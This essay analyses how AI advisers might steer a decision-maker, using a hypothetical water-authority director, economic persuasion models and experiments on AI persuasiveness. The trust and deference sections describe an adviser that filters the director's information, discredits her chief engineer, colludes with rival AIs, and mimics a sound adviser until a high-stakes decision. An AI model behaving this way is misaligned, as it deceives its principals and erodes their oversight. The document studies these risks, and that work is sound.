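A small advantage in persuasion is worth more when the person persuaded has authority. An adviser that wins over one more voter in a thousand gains a thousand votes in an electorate of a million, but one that wins over the head of an organisation on a single question gains the whole organisation's capacity to act on it. An obedient executor increases this effect. If the director told a human crew to dismantle the eastern works, some of them might object, delay or talk to a newspaper, but an executor that does just what she instructs will start work.

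People who make this argument point out that twentieth-century dictators gained enough power to direct whole economies and build new weapons with human abilities. An AI with aims of its own could support several ambitious people at once and put its effort behind whichever of them made progress. The heads of AI companies would be natural early targets because they tend to expect AI to turn out well, and most people think highly of what they have helped to make. Their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere, so a chief executive who came to trust a model completely could give it a great deal of access without the model having to win over anyone else.

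Chatbots already influence some users very strongly, and a few have wrecked their lives over what a chatbot encouraged them to believe. These cases show that some people are very susceptible to systems that are not especially clever. The people affected are probably more vulnerable than average, so the cases are weak evidence of how the head of a water authority would behave.

The historical argument also has a weakness, because famous persuaders owed much to their circumstances. Rasputin influenced the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their son's haemophilia, and men who resented his influence murdered him. Dictators had propaganda posters in the streets. For each one who succeeded, many others with the same ambitions failed. The usual answer is that an AI could wait for suitable circumstances and would need to succeed only once. Rasputin's case is also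 less reassuring than it seems, because he only had to persuade two people, one of whom ruled Russia.

### Advisers who arrange exchanges

The argument from exchange also has an answer, which is that somebody with nothing to offer can still arrange trades between other people and gain influence from each trade. Lyndon Johnson did this as Democratic leader in the US Senate in the 1950s. The post carried little formal power, and his two predecessors had lost their seats. Committee places went largely by seniority, so many senators sat on committees they did not much want. Johnson treated all 203 places as open to exchange and persuaded senators to swap. The senators got places they valued more, and he got the credit. He traded votes, campaign money and local projects in the same way, and many senators who dealt with him neither liked nor trusted him.

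An AI adviser could look for such bargains on a much larger scale. Suppose the water authority's adviser also handles correspondence with the board, the staff union and neighbouring utilities. It might find that the union would accept closure in return for jobs at the western works, that a neighbouring utility would pay for spare pipe capacity, and that the board wants a lower bill before the next election. It could then bring the director a plan that everyone supports. Nobody has lied to her, and she may be better off.

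This kind of persuasion is honest, so it sets a minimum for how persuasive a capable AI could be. It is also hard for people to resist collectively. Anyone who refuses a good bargain loses all its benefits but hardly slows the adviser's growing influence, because everyone else still accepts. Competition would force advisers to make better offers and keep less for themselves, unless the best one used its early gains to move further ahead.

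Burtell and Woodside's survey includes a small demonstration of persuasion by exchange. Cicero, an AI built by researchers at Meta, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private before they move. It predicted what other players intended and adjusted its messages accordingly, and it came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Cicero could offer military support on the board, which the chatbot on the director's laptop cannot. Its success is therefore consistent with both views, and it took place in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

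### Trust and control of information

The most serious part of the case concerns an adviser that is nearly always right. Suppose the water authority's adviser once warned the director that a water main was about to fail. She overruled it, the main burst, and the repairs were very expensive. The adviser then spent weeks helping her put things right. Since then she has listened when it disagrees with her. Now it wants the eastern works closed, and her chief engineer is the leading opponent. It tells her he has been neglecting his job.

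She has no particular reason to doubt this, because the AI has told her many surprising things that proved correct. Her deputy got the same impression from an AI summary of the maintenance logs. A consultant who used the same system wrote a report criticising the engineer's past decisions. When the director asks for the evidence in the engineer's favour, she gets a weak selection. She ends up distrusting the one person who would have told her what was wrong with the plan, though she never believed anything absurd.

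This story shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not that it is likely. It assumes that the adviser is trying hard to deceive and that the organisation has taken no precautions. The adviser does not need to be eloquent, though, because its influence comes from its past success and its position between the director and most of what she reads.

Incentives also discourage her from checking. Checking takes time, and the better the adviser is, the less often it finds a problem. A director who verifies everything will work more slowly than a counterpart who does not. People who hold this view expect that sceptics will tend to fall behind, and that staying independent will become harder as AI systems write more of the memos and reports officials receive.

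Burtell and Woodside describe an early form of the same process in companion chatbots. Users of one such chatbot, Replika, fairly quickly began sharing intimate details of their lives. Burtell and Woodside warn that someone could later use this kind of trust to persuade people. They imagine a chatbot that asks a user what he thought of an election debate, then gently casts doubt on one candidate's competence. They also argue that a system can persuade without anyone intending it. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language, and while doing so he became convinced that it was sentient. Google did not want him to believe this, and his job was to examine the system critically.

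On this view, the director also cannot rely on asking someone else. If the adviser summarises her documents and decides what deserves her attention, it may never show her the other side, or may present it unfavourably. A displaced engineer who gets into her office is still one voice against everything else she has read. A rival AI might help, but it may be unable to detect the deception or report it, and it might have its own reasons to go along with it. If two advisers accused each other in front of her, she might learn something, or she might ignore the quarrel and stay with the one she knew.

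The reply about rival AIs depends heavily on the assumption that different systems would collude, which nobody can settle in advance. The point about filtering is stronger, but it holds only while the director relies on the adviser for what she sees, and she can still go and read a pressure gauge herself.

### Persuasion or deference

One response to stories of this kind is that the mechanism is mostly right but shouldn't be called persuasion. If the adviser's power comes from being competent and trusted, the danger is that leaders will defer to it, and its persuasive skill matters little.

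Those who take this line expect AI advisers to resemble the human experts that governments already use, who are often biased and sometimes influential but seldom extraordinarily persuasive. They would expect much worse only if leaders had to defer on nearly everything. That would happen if leaders could not understand the choices even with the help of advisers arguing against one another, and the simple fallback options were also disastrous. Neither condition holds for the eastern works, because the director's engineers can follow the argument and she can leave the works open if she is in doubt. Both might hold if pressure were collapsing across the city and only the adviser could calculate how to restore it.

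People who fear persuasive AI concede that the adviser need not be remarkably good at arguing. But they think human experts have done limited damage for reasons that will not last. Each expert could influence only a few decision-makers, who still did most of the thinking about whether he was telling the truth and what he stood to gain. An AI adviser could serve thousands of officials at once and do much of that thinking for them.

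The two sides disagree partly because they picture different systems. The more worried side has in mind AI that does every kind of remote work better than people and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. The other side usually has somewhat weaker systems in mind, and it agrees that people would be strongly tempted to defer to the stronger ones. But it thinks "persuasion" is a misleading name because it suggests the wrong remedy. In its view, the task is to build advisers on policy and strategy that deserve to be trusted when people can no longer follow the argument.

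People can defer even to an incompetent adviser. When a British police force argued for keeping an Israeli football club's supporters away from a match, its evidence included an earlier visit by the team to Britain that an AI tool had made up. The officers had faced no argument or emotional appeal. They accepted a plausible statement without checking it.

The distinction matters because the three limits on an adviser all assume that it needs to persuade the director, and an adviser she defers to does not. A director who defers asks no questions, so the delay may shrink to the time she needs to read one line. The record contains a recommendation and the word "approved", with no argument for an auditor to test. Her endorsement no longer keeps out plans she would reject after thinking about them, because she has not thought about this one. Rules aimed at persuasion would not help much either.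 A ban on emotional appeals, for example, would hamper only an adviser that still had to win her over.

Deferring can be sensible, which makes it hard to guard against. Suppose the director initially sees a 50% chance that her adviser is sound, a 45% chance that it is mediocre and gives good recommendations only four times out of five, and a 5% chance that it is competent but patient, giving good advice until a decision comes along that it wants to influence. It then makes forty good recommendations in a row. A mediocre adviser would manage this about once in 7,500 attempts (0.8 to the power of 40), so she can practically rule that out. A patient adviser would have produced the same record as a sound one, so sound is still ten times as likely as patient. The probability that her adviser is patient has risen from 5% to about 9%.

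In the earlier example, honest advice about the eastern works was worth 0.6 to her and misleading advice was worth −1. Deferring is then worth 10/11 × 0.6 − 1/11 × 1, or about 0.45, and ignoring the advice is worth 0, so she ought to defer if those are her only choices. Ignoring the advice becomes the better choice only if misleading advice would lose her more than 6. A long record of success is therefore a good reason to trust the adviser with ordinary decisions, but a poor reason to trust it with the rare decision that could ruin the authority, which is when a patient adviser would choose to mislead her.

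Carlsmith raises the same difficulty for developers. If an AI knows which situations its developers can safely test, and is waiting for one they cannot, they learn less from its good behaviour in tests than they would from successful tests in ordinary engineering.

Deference also complicates Herd's proposal, which relies on the principal to keep questioning the system for months or years. If it answers well, she will come to see questioning it as a waste of time. His suggestion that she ask for analysis as well as advice would partly solve this, since it keeps her weighing the case, but she has to keep asking even after many good answers.

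### Four points on which the views part

Both sides can agree that the executor will do as it is told and that the adviser will sometimes be able to influence the director. They disagree about four things that determine how much harm this could cause.

1. *How much the need for agreement caps an adviser's gains.* If the director can tell which plans serve her, the adviser has to offer her something worthwhile each time, and its own gains come only from choosing among plans she would accept anyway. The more worried side thinks this leaves it a great deal of room, because there may be many such plans and a clever adviser can arrange new ones by trading among other people.

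2. *How far advice moves people.* Those who see agreement as a real safeguard expect an adviser with no money, friendship or authority to have limited influence, whatever its intelligence. The others think that ordinary human persuasiveness is enough when the person being advised is a leader, and that trust can take the place of incentives. Controlled experiments can measure part of this, though most of their subjects do not run anything.

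3. *How carefully and slowly people review advice.* Herd's routine needs a principal who keeps questioning the system as it improves. The story of the director and her chief engineer needs one who is busy and has learned that checking rarely pays. The time that obedience is supposed to buy depends on which of them is closer to how people behave after a year of good advice.

4. *Whether a record exposes steering.* If somebody can find the lies afterwards, the files deter an adviser that expects to be consulted again. But an adviser that selects true statements leaves no lie to find. An auditor who looks for independent support may also find several documents that agree, all of which the same system helped to write.

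## How much an adviser can gain from a principal who must agree

Economists have studied the endorsement limit for more than forty years under other names. In their models, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, but the receiver makes the decision, so the sender can get its way only by changing what she believes. The adviser is in the same position with the director. These models show how often an adviser can win agreement to a plan that is bad for the person deciding, and which of that person's abilities this depends on.

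### An adviser that can only talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk, in which messages do not directly affect payoffs and the receiver cannot verify them. They found that a biased sender who knows the exact value of some quantity will report only which of several ranges it falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such outcomes exist and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.

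Suppose the director has to decide what share of the pumps at the western works to replace. The share that is worn out is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and only the adviser knows it. She wants to replace exactly that share, and her loss is proportional to the square of her error. The pump seller's adviser wants her to replace 12 percentage points more than that.

If the principal believed whatever figure the adviser gave her, it would add 12 points to the true share. If she expected this and subtracted 12, it would add 24. No exact figure is credible, but a vaguer statement can be. The adviser can say either that at most 26% of the pumps are worn out or that more than 26% are. She then replaces 13% or 63% of them, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true share is exactly 26%, the adviser would like her to replace 38%, which is 25 points from either response. Below 26%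 it prefers the lower response and above 26% the higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, where b is the bias, so N ranges fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 1 point allows up to seven ranges, and a bias of 4 points allows up to four. A bias of 25 points or more allows only one, so she learns nothing from the adviser.

Even the crude two-way statement helps the director. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from 29 points without advice to 19 with it. The adviser's bias also hurts the adviser, whose average loss is more than three times what it would be if the director knew the exact share. The adviser would do better if it could prove it was telling the truth.

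Cheap talk is much less useful when the adviser wants approval regardless of the facts. An adviser that gains whenever the director approves a plan will call every plan good, so she learns nothing from its praise. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, but talking leaves them no better off than silence when their interests are directly opposed.

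In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the role of the biased sender and told them the payoffs. The models typically announced the true value plus their own bias rather than a range, so a receiver who had seen enough messages could subtract the bias and recover the truth. With a bias of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, the messages of seven of the models carried about 82% of the information available, compared with 18% in the theory's most informative outcome. The 82% figure excludes the eighth model because too many of its messages broke the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

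These results suggest that current models do not spontaneously hide information when given a biased goal. But the four models that reason at length before answering could often state the theory's ranges once the prompt told them how many there should be. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also point out that vagueness would not have helped the sender in their experiment, because the receiver was a statistical procedure already calibrated to the sender. They conclude that the results do not show what the models would do where vagueness does help. If the director took the figures at face value, she would still buy 12 points too many pumps.

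### An adviser that chooses what to investigate

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) gave the sender more power. Their sender decides in advance how to investigate a question, including which tests to run and how strict to make them. The receiver sees that decision, and the sender must then report the result truthfully. The receiver is a rational Bayesian, so she updates her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants.

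"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The same numbers can describe an adviser that brings a director a steady stream of plans, three in ten of which are good. Approving a good plan is worth +1 to the director, approving a bad one is worth -1, and refusing is worth 0, so she approves a plan when the probability that it is good is at least 0.5. The adviser gains from every approval.

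1. Without advice, each plan is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to her on average. She refuses them all and gets 0.
2. A fully honest adviser recommends only the good plans. She approves 30% of what comes to her and gets 0.3 per plan.
3. A steering adviser recommends every good plan and also recommends bad plans with probability 3/7. Out of 100 plans, it recommends 30 good ones and 30 bad ones.
4. She knows this is how it works, so a recommendation tells her that the plan is as likely to be good as bad. That just meets her threshold, and she approves 60% of all plans.
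5. Her gains from the 30 good plans and her losses from the 30 bad ones cancel. She gets 0, as she would with no adviser.

The adviser cannot get more than 60% of plans approved, because at least half of the plans the director approves must be good and only 30 in every 100 are. More generally, a rational person's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to what she believed before. Here the director puts the chance that a plan is good at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the rest, which averages to her initial 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction rationality imposes on her beliefs, and that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game. An adviser that could lie or stay silent would therefore still not get this director to approve more than 60% of plans.

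Her agreement therefore limits what the adviser can gain and ensures that a rational principal doesn't lose on average. But it doesn't ensure that she gains from having an adviser, because the steering adviser takes all of the 0.3 that an honest one would have given her.

The steering adviser never rejects a good plan, and it truthfully tells her to refuse 40 of the 70 bad ones. These refusals make its recommendations credible enough to get the other 30 approved. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells certain buyers that a model is not for them. The adviser also doesn't need elaborate evidence, since they prove that a sender can achieve just as much with a bare recommendation that the receiver finds it sensible to follow.

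The result depends on the director knowing how the adviser investigates and on the adviser sticking to that method. Kamenica and Gentzkow give cases where this is realistic, including legal duties to disclose, contracts, reputations and drug trials whose design must be registered in advance. They also show that the adviser can conceal some of its findings without changing the outcome, as long as the director can verify whatever is reported and knows how the adviser investigated. So even verifiable information, which Aghion and Tirole call hard information, does not prevent an adviser that decides what to measure from steering the director.

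An AI adviser might come closer to this kind of commitment than a human one, because a developer trains it once and many customers then use the same system. A director could in principle learn from other customers' experience how often its recommendations turn out well. But the developer can also update the system, and it may behave differently when a decision matters more.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence on whether AI systems can play this game. Larger language models chose what to disclose in ways closer to the theory's predictions than smaller ones did. The receivers were also language models, which only approximate Bayesian reasoning, and they varied considerably in how far they changed their opinions.

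### Stakes, interests and the director's own sources

The cap is tighter when bad plans do more harm. If a good plan is worth 1 and a bad one does harm L, the director approves a plan only if the probability that it is good is at least L/(1 + L). Suppose again that 30% of plans are good. The adviser can then get at most 30/L bad plans past her in every 100. That is 30 when L is 1, seven or eight when L is 4, and about one in every 330 plans when L is 99. This supports the claim that a director would not agree to cut off the city's hospitals, as long as she understands how bad that would be. If the adviser reaches the cap, her average benefit is still zero, because the harm from the few bad plans cancels the gains from the good ones.

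In the earlier drought example, closing the eastern works had a 0.6 chance of success, and the loss from failure would be four times the gain from success, so the director needs a probability of at least 0.8 to approve it. An adviser whose steering she understood could get her approval up to 75% of the time, leaving her with 0 on average. The misled director lost 1 on average, which cannot happen to the rational director in this model.

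How much the adviser reveals also depends on the form its interest takes. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist funds a study to influence a politician who wants to choose the best policy. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the best policy and a fixed position of its own. The lobbyist does best by revealing everything if the best policy has more than half the weight, however extreme the fixed position is, and by revealing nothing if it has less than half. The pump seller's adviser, which always wants 12 points more than the true figure, would also reveal everything if it could commit itself. The adviser that wants approval for everything is more dangerous. An adviser whose interests are closer to the director's may still reveal less, because a receptive director may need to be told less to make the decision it wants.

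The director's own sources of information matter too. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that when the judge sees the evidence for guilt, even a little more information would make her better off, because she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. A modest check could likewise help the director. Suppose her engineers review every recommended plan, exposing one bad plan in five and never rejecting a good one. If the adviser does not expect the review, the director avoids 6 of the 30 bad plans and gains 0.06 per plan.

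An adviser that knows about the review can adjust to it. It recommends 37 or 38 bad plans in every 100 instead of 30, the engineers catch a fifth of them, and 30 still get through, so the principal's gain is 0 again. She does better with engineers who can confirm one good plan in five with certainty. Without any adviser, they would let her approve 6 good plans in every 100, which is worth 0.06 per plan, and the steering adviser can no longer push her below that. In both cases she gains exactly what the engineers could have given her on their own. For the first kind of review that is nothing, because it could never raise a plan's chance of being good from 0.3 to her threshold.

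### What the director has to know

Kamenica (2019) describes this literature as being about decision makers who understand how information is generated and who react to it as Bayesians. Kamenica and Gentzkow draw the corollary that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason. For the director, endorsement provides the protection described above if she meets three conditions:

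- Her prior is correct, so she knows how often plans of this kind are good before she hears any advice.
- She knows how the adviser selects what it tells her.
- She updates correctly on what she hears, giving each piece of evidence its proper weight.

The executor's obedience does not secure any of these.

Suppose she believes that 45% of plans are good when the true figure is still 30%. She would then consider a recommendation good enough even if the adviser endorsed 82% of the bad plans. She would approve 87 plans in every 100, of which 57 are bad, and lose 0.27 per plan while believing that she was breaking even. She could discover this eventually, because she expects half of her approved plans to fail and two-thirds would.

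The adviser may itself have caused the wrong prior. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) models this by separating evidence from framing, which it defines as a message that moves the receiver's beliefs, possibly in a non-Bayesian way. For example, a background briefing that describes the closures as routine efficiency measures could raise her starting estimate before she has read any evidence. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* analyses the case where sender and receiver start from different beliefs.

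A mistake about the adviser can do more harm than a moderately wrong prior. If the director thinks her adviser is honest but it recommends everything, she approves every plan and loses 0.4 on each. As in the drought example, she can rationally approve despite doubts about its honesty, and here a 4/7 chance (57%) that it is honest is enough. Suppose many directors put the chance at 4/7, and exactly four in seven of them do have honest advisers. Together they break even, but the three in seven with bad advisers lose 0.4 on every plan. The guarantee against net loss holds on average, so a person with only one adviser may still lose overall.

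### Counting the same evidence several times

The director might check a recommendation by looking for other support. This helps only if that support is independent, and people often fail to notice when it is not. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a receiver who interprets each source correctly on its own but treats the sources as independent when they may not be. They cite experiments documenting this tendency, called correlation neglect.

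Suppose a demand forecast supports a plan, and such a forecast is 1.5 times as likely when the plan is good as when it is bad. The director starts from odds of 3 to 7 that the plan is good. The forecast raises them to 4.5 to 7, a probability of 39%, so she should refuse. But a consultant's report and a memo from her deputy, both based on the same forecast, also support the plan. If she counts them as separate evidence, she multiplies her starting odds by 1.5 three times and gets about 10.1 to 7, an apparent probability of 59%. That passes her threshold, although she has learned nothing beyond the forecast.

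Levy and colleagues work out how an adviser that wants approval for everything can exploit this systematically when the receiver has the same 50% threshold. If the adviser passes bad plans with probability x, each copy of its signal multiplies the odds that a plan is good by 1/x, and the director thinks m copies multiply them by (1/x)^m. She needs the odds to rise by a factor of 7/3, so x can be as high as (3/7)^(1/m). The table applies this formula to the director's plans.

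| Copies she treats as independent | Bad plans the adviser can pass | Approvals per 100 plans | Her average result per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 65% | 76 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 75% | 83 | −0.23 |
| 10 | 92% | 94 | −0.34 |

Levy and colleagues prove that the probability of approval approaches 1 as the number of copies grows. Each signal can carry almost no information, because the receiver is very sensitive to many weak signals that all support the same conclusion. This can happen even if the director in this example knows exactly how reliable each document is, so she has to meet the second condition for every source and also know how the sources depend on one another.

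Their main theorem is more general. A sender with enough signals can make the receiver hold almost any belief it chooses in each state of the world, with probability approaching 1. It could, for example, convince her that good plans are bad and bad plans are good. To do this, the sender needs a mixture of sources that partly disagree. Repetition is not enough, because a signal that favours a plan has to appear more often when the plan is good.

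In one example, the receiver starts out 50% confident in each answer, and the sender wants her to be at least two-thirds confident in the wrong one. The sender succeeds a third of the time with one signal, half the time with three, and two-thirds of the time with ten. When it succeeds with ten signals, six point to the wrong answer and four to the right one. To the director, this would look like a healthy range of opinion. If she knew how the sender had combined the signals, she could work out the truth with certainty from the same documents.

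Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, in which the receiver does not notice any correlation between signals and the sender can use many signals and commit to an elaborate plan for combining them. They also report that Alonso and Câmara, in a similar example about a receiver with a wrong prior, found that full manipulation was impossible. The simplest version, in which several documents repeat one forecast, requires a much less contrived setup. It could happen without anyone intending to steer the director if she, her deputy and the consultant all use the same AI system. She can reduce the risk by asking where each document got its figures, which is easier than judging the figures themselves.

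### Supplying the interpretation

The director may have all the relevant facts and still rely on the adviser to interpret them. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study persuaders who cannot change the data but can propose an interpretation of it. The receiver compares this interpretation with her own and adopts whichever makes the observed data more likely, given her prior. She doesn't come up with new interpretations, and she doesn't account for the persuader having chosen its interpretation after seeing the data.

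Suppose leaks in the eastern districts fell last quarter. The director thinks leaks fall in half of all quarters whether or not closure is a good plan, so her estimate that it is a good plan stays at 30%. The adviser proposes that leaks always fall when closure is a good plan and fall only 29% of the time when it is a bad one. Under this explanation, the chance of a fall is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.29, or about 0.5, so it fits the data as well as her own does. If she adopts it, her estimate rises to 0.3/0.5, or 60%, and she approves.

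If leaks had risen instead, the adviser could have told the same story about rises, and the principal would still have reached 60%. The rational receiver in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model could not reach 60% in both cases, because her beliefs have to average out to her prior. The adviser can get every plan approved this way, and the principal loses 0.4 per plan on average even though every fact she has is true.

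Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader cannot raise the probability of anything above the receiver's prior divided by the probability of the data under the receiver's own reading. An adviser can therefore move a principal from 0.3 to 0.5 only if the data had a probability of 0.6 or less under the principal's own reading. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this as a trade-off between fit and movement. A reading that makes the data unsurprising gives the principal little reason to change her mind, and one that would change it a great deal tends to look too good to be true. They observe that nobody could persuade you that a basketball player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw.

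The limit is loose when the record is mixed. In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. Suppose the western works likewise failed in two droughts and then coped in three. If the director thinks the works' chance of coping has never changed, and she starts by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, she puts the chance that they cope next time at 4/7, or 57%, well below the 80% she needs to approve closure.

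The adviser says that a refit after the second drought changed everything, so only the last three droughts count. The principal's estimate rises to exactly 80% (4/5), and she approves. The new reading makes the five outcomes five times as likely as her own reading does (8.3% against 1.7%), so it comes out ahead in the comparison even if hers was true. At the true probability of 57%, closure is worth about −1.1 to her. If she were willing to consider any reading, the adviser could raise her estimate to 99%.

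More data does not necessarily protect the director. Data with only one possible reading constrain the persuader, and enough of them make persuasion impossible, but a longer record that is open to interpretation gives the persuader more places to claim that something changed. The director should therefore prefer a few measurements whose meaning she and her engineers settled beforehand. Settling the meaning in advance does not fully protect her if the adviser takes part. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies a persuader who supplies readings of possible events without knowing which event the receiver will observe.

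Schwartzstein and Sunderam make strong assumptions about the receiver's naivety. They report that their main results survive, in weaker form, if she demands a better fit from persuaders with a stake in the outcome or averages over the readings instead of choosing one. A persuader's interpretation can also help her. Their online appendix divides the effect of persuasion into the value of replacing her own reading with the true one and the further effect of the persuader's slant. A director who cannot make sense of the drought records might gain more from getting the true reading than she loses from the slant.

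In this model, hiring a second adviser with the opposite interest helps less than one might hope. Each adviser needs a reading that fits the data better than its rival's, and the best-fitting readings make the past look inevitable and therefore uninformative. If the director is open to any reading, she ends up back at her prior, whatever the data are. If an honest second adviser insists on the true reading of the five droughts, which includes a good deal of chance, a rival can still persuade the director that the works have a 99% chance of coping. If the honest adviser instead offers whatever reading best leads her to the correct estimate, the rival can persuade her of at most 76%, but the adviser has told her something untrue about the past.

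With two opposed advisers, the director would return to 50% and keep the eastern works open, which is the right decision on that record. But she would also keep it open if the western works had coped in all five droughts, even though the true reading would then put the western works' chance of coping at 86%, which is high enough to justify closure.

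## How far AI advisers move people's opinions and choices

Economists' models of advice assume how people respond to it, but experiments can measure the response. In a typical experiment, a paid participant types to an AI for a few minutes and then gives an opinion or makes a small choice. The researchers compare the result with what people do after a different conversation, or none. The participants don't have the responsibilities of someone running a water authority, but their answers help to settle whether an adviser that can only talk has little influence.

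### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI against people who persuade professionally or competitively. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The paper replaces a June 2026 version whose figures differ.

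In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement beyond the control group's. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by supplying information, which had worked best in earlier research.

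On average across the three experiments, the AI moved people about 12.9 points further than the control conversation did. Every group of human persuaders moved them less than the AI did.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
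| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and earned more the closer they came to the AI's results. For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave them eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used about 50% more checkable facts. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

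The table compares the coached debaters with the AI's score in the second experiment, and everyone else with the AI's average over all three experiments. In the first experiment alone, the uncoached debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points, so coaching may have narrowed the gap by about a third. Even the best single persuader among the lay people and debaters had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in those two experiments.

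For the director, the result for opponents matters more than the average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans. A director who doubts that the eastern works should close is like those opponents, and her adviser needs only to move her from doubt to support, however slight. Some of the people who switched had presumably been only mildly opposed, and an average across other people doesn't give the odds for any one person.

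The figures also give some support to people who doubt that AI persuasion is a new kind of danger. The coached debaters achieved about 70% of the AI's effect, so a director who takes advice from able, well-prepared people already faces most of that influence.

### How many claims an adviser can make

The AI's lead depended on how much it could write. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This AI had no lead over the coached debaters (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way) and did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI.

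The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 without the limit. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people moved. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their sense of being understood fell only about half as much as those ratings. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who said they relied on facts.

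This does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the limit reduced the AI's length, speed and content all at once, and there were only 13 group averages. But the result is evidence against the prediction that AI will find words nobody can resist. At human length and speed, these models were about as persuasive as a very well-prepared debater.

But the water authority's adviser would have no such limit on length or speed, and it could give the director thirty reasons to close the eastern works before her chief engineer had typed one. Human advisers can make up some of the difference by preparing. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so their human persuaders had to write each message during the conversation, whereas a consultant could give the director a report that took a month to write.

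Participants were poor judges of whether the claims were true. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying or making things up when a larger share of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

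In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a principal is safe from loss on average only if she gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. These participants apparently did not, and they may have shown correlation neglect by treating 37 claims from one source as 37 independent findings. Hackenburg and colleagues mention other explanations that fit equally well. People may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to contain one that appeals to them.

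### Right and wrong advice in a paid quiz

A quiz has correct answers, so it can show whether persuasion left people better or worse off, which an experiment about policy proposals cannot. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 888 people who each answered ten two-choice questions. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and participants earned money for correct answers.

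A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted during the quiz with either Claude or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the figure rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, it fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer Claude recommended 46% of the time, but about 30% would have gone wrong by themselves, so Claude misled roughly 15 people in every 100.

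A quiz taker whose persuader was right half the time would score 70.2% with a human persuader, the same as alone, and about 68.8% with Claude, a difference small enough to be chance. A rational listener should not do worse by listening. These listeners did not clearly do worse, but they gained nothing, much like the director whose steering adviser recommends as many bad plans as good ones. If people had followed Claude just as readily whatever its record, it would have needed to be right about 55% of the time before listening to it raised their scores.

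Quiz takers followed Claude less readily as the quiz went on. On the first question, they complied with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with human persuaders, and this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. Almost all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, and their compliance afterwards fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance with human persuaders did not change after the same experience. Liu and colleagues had not planned these last analyses, so their findings are less certain than the main results.

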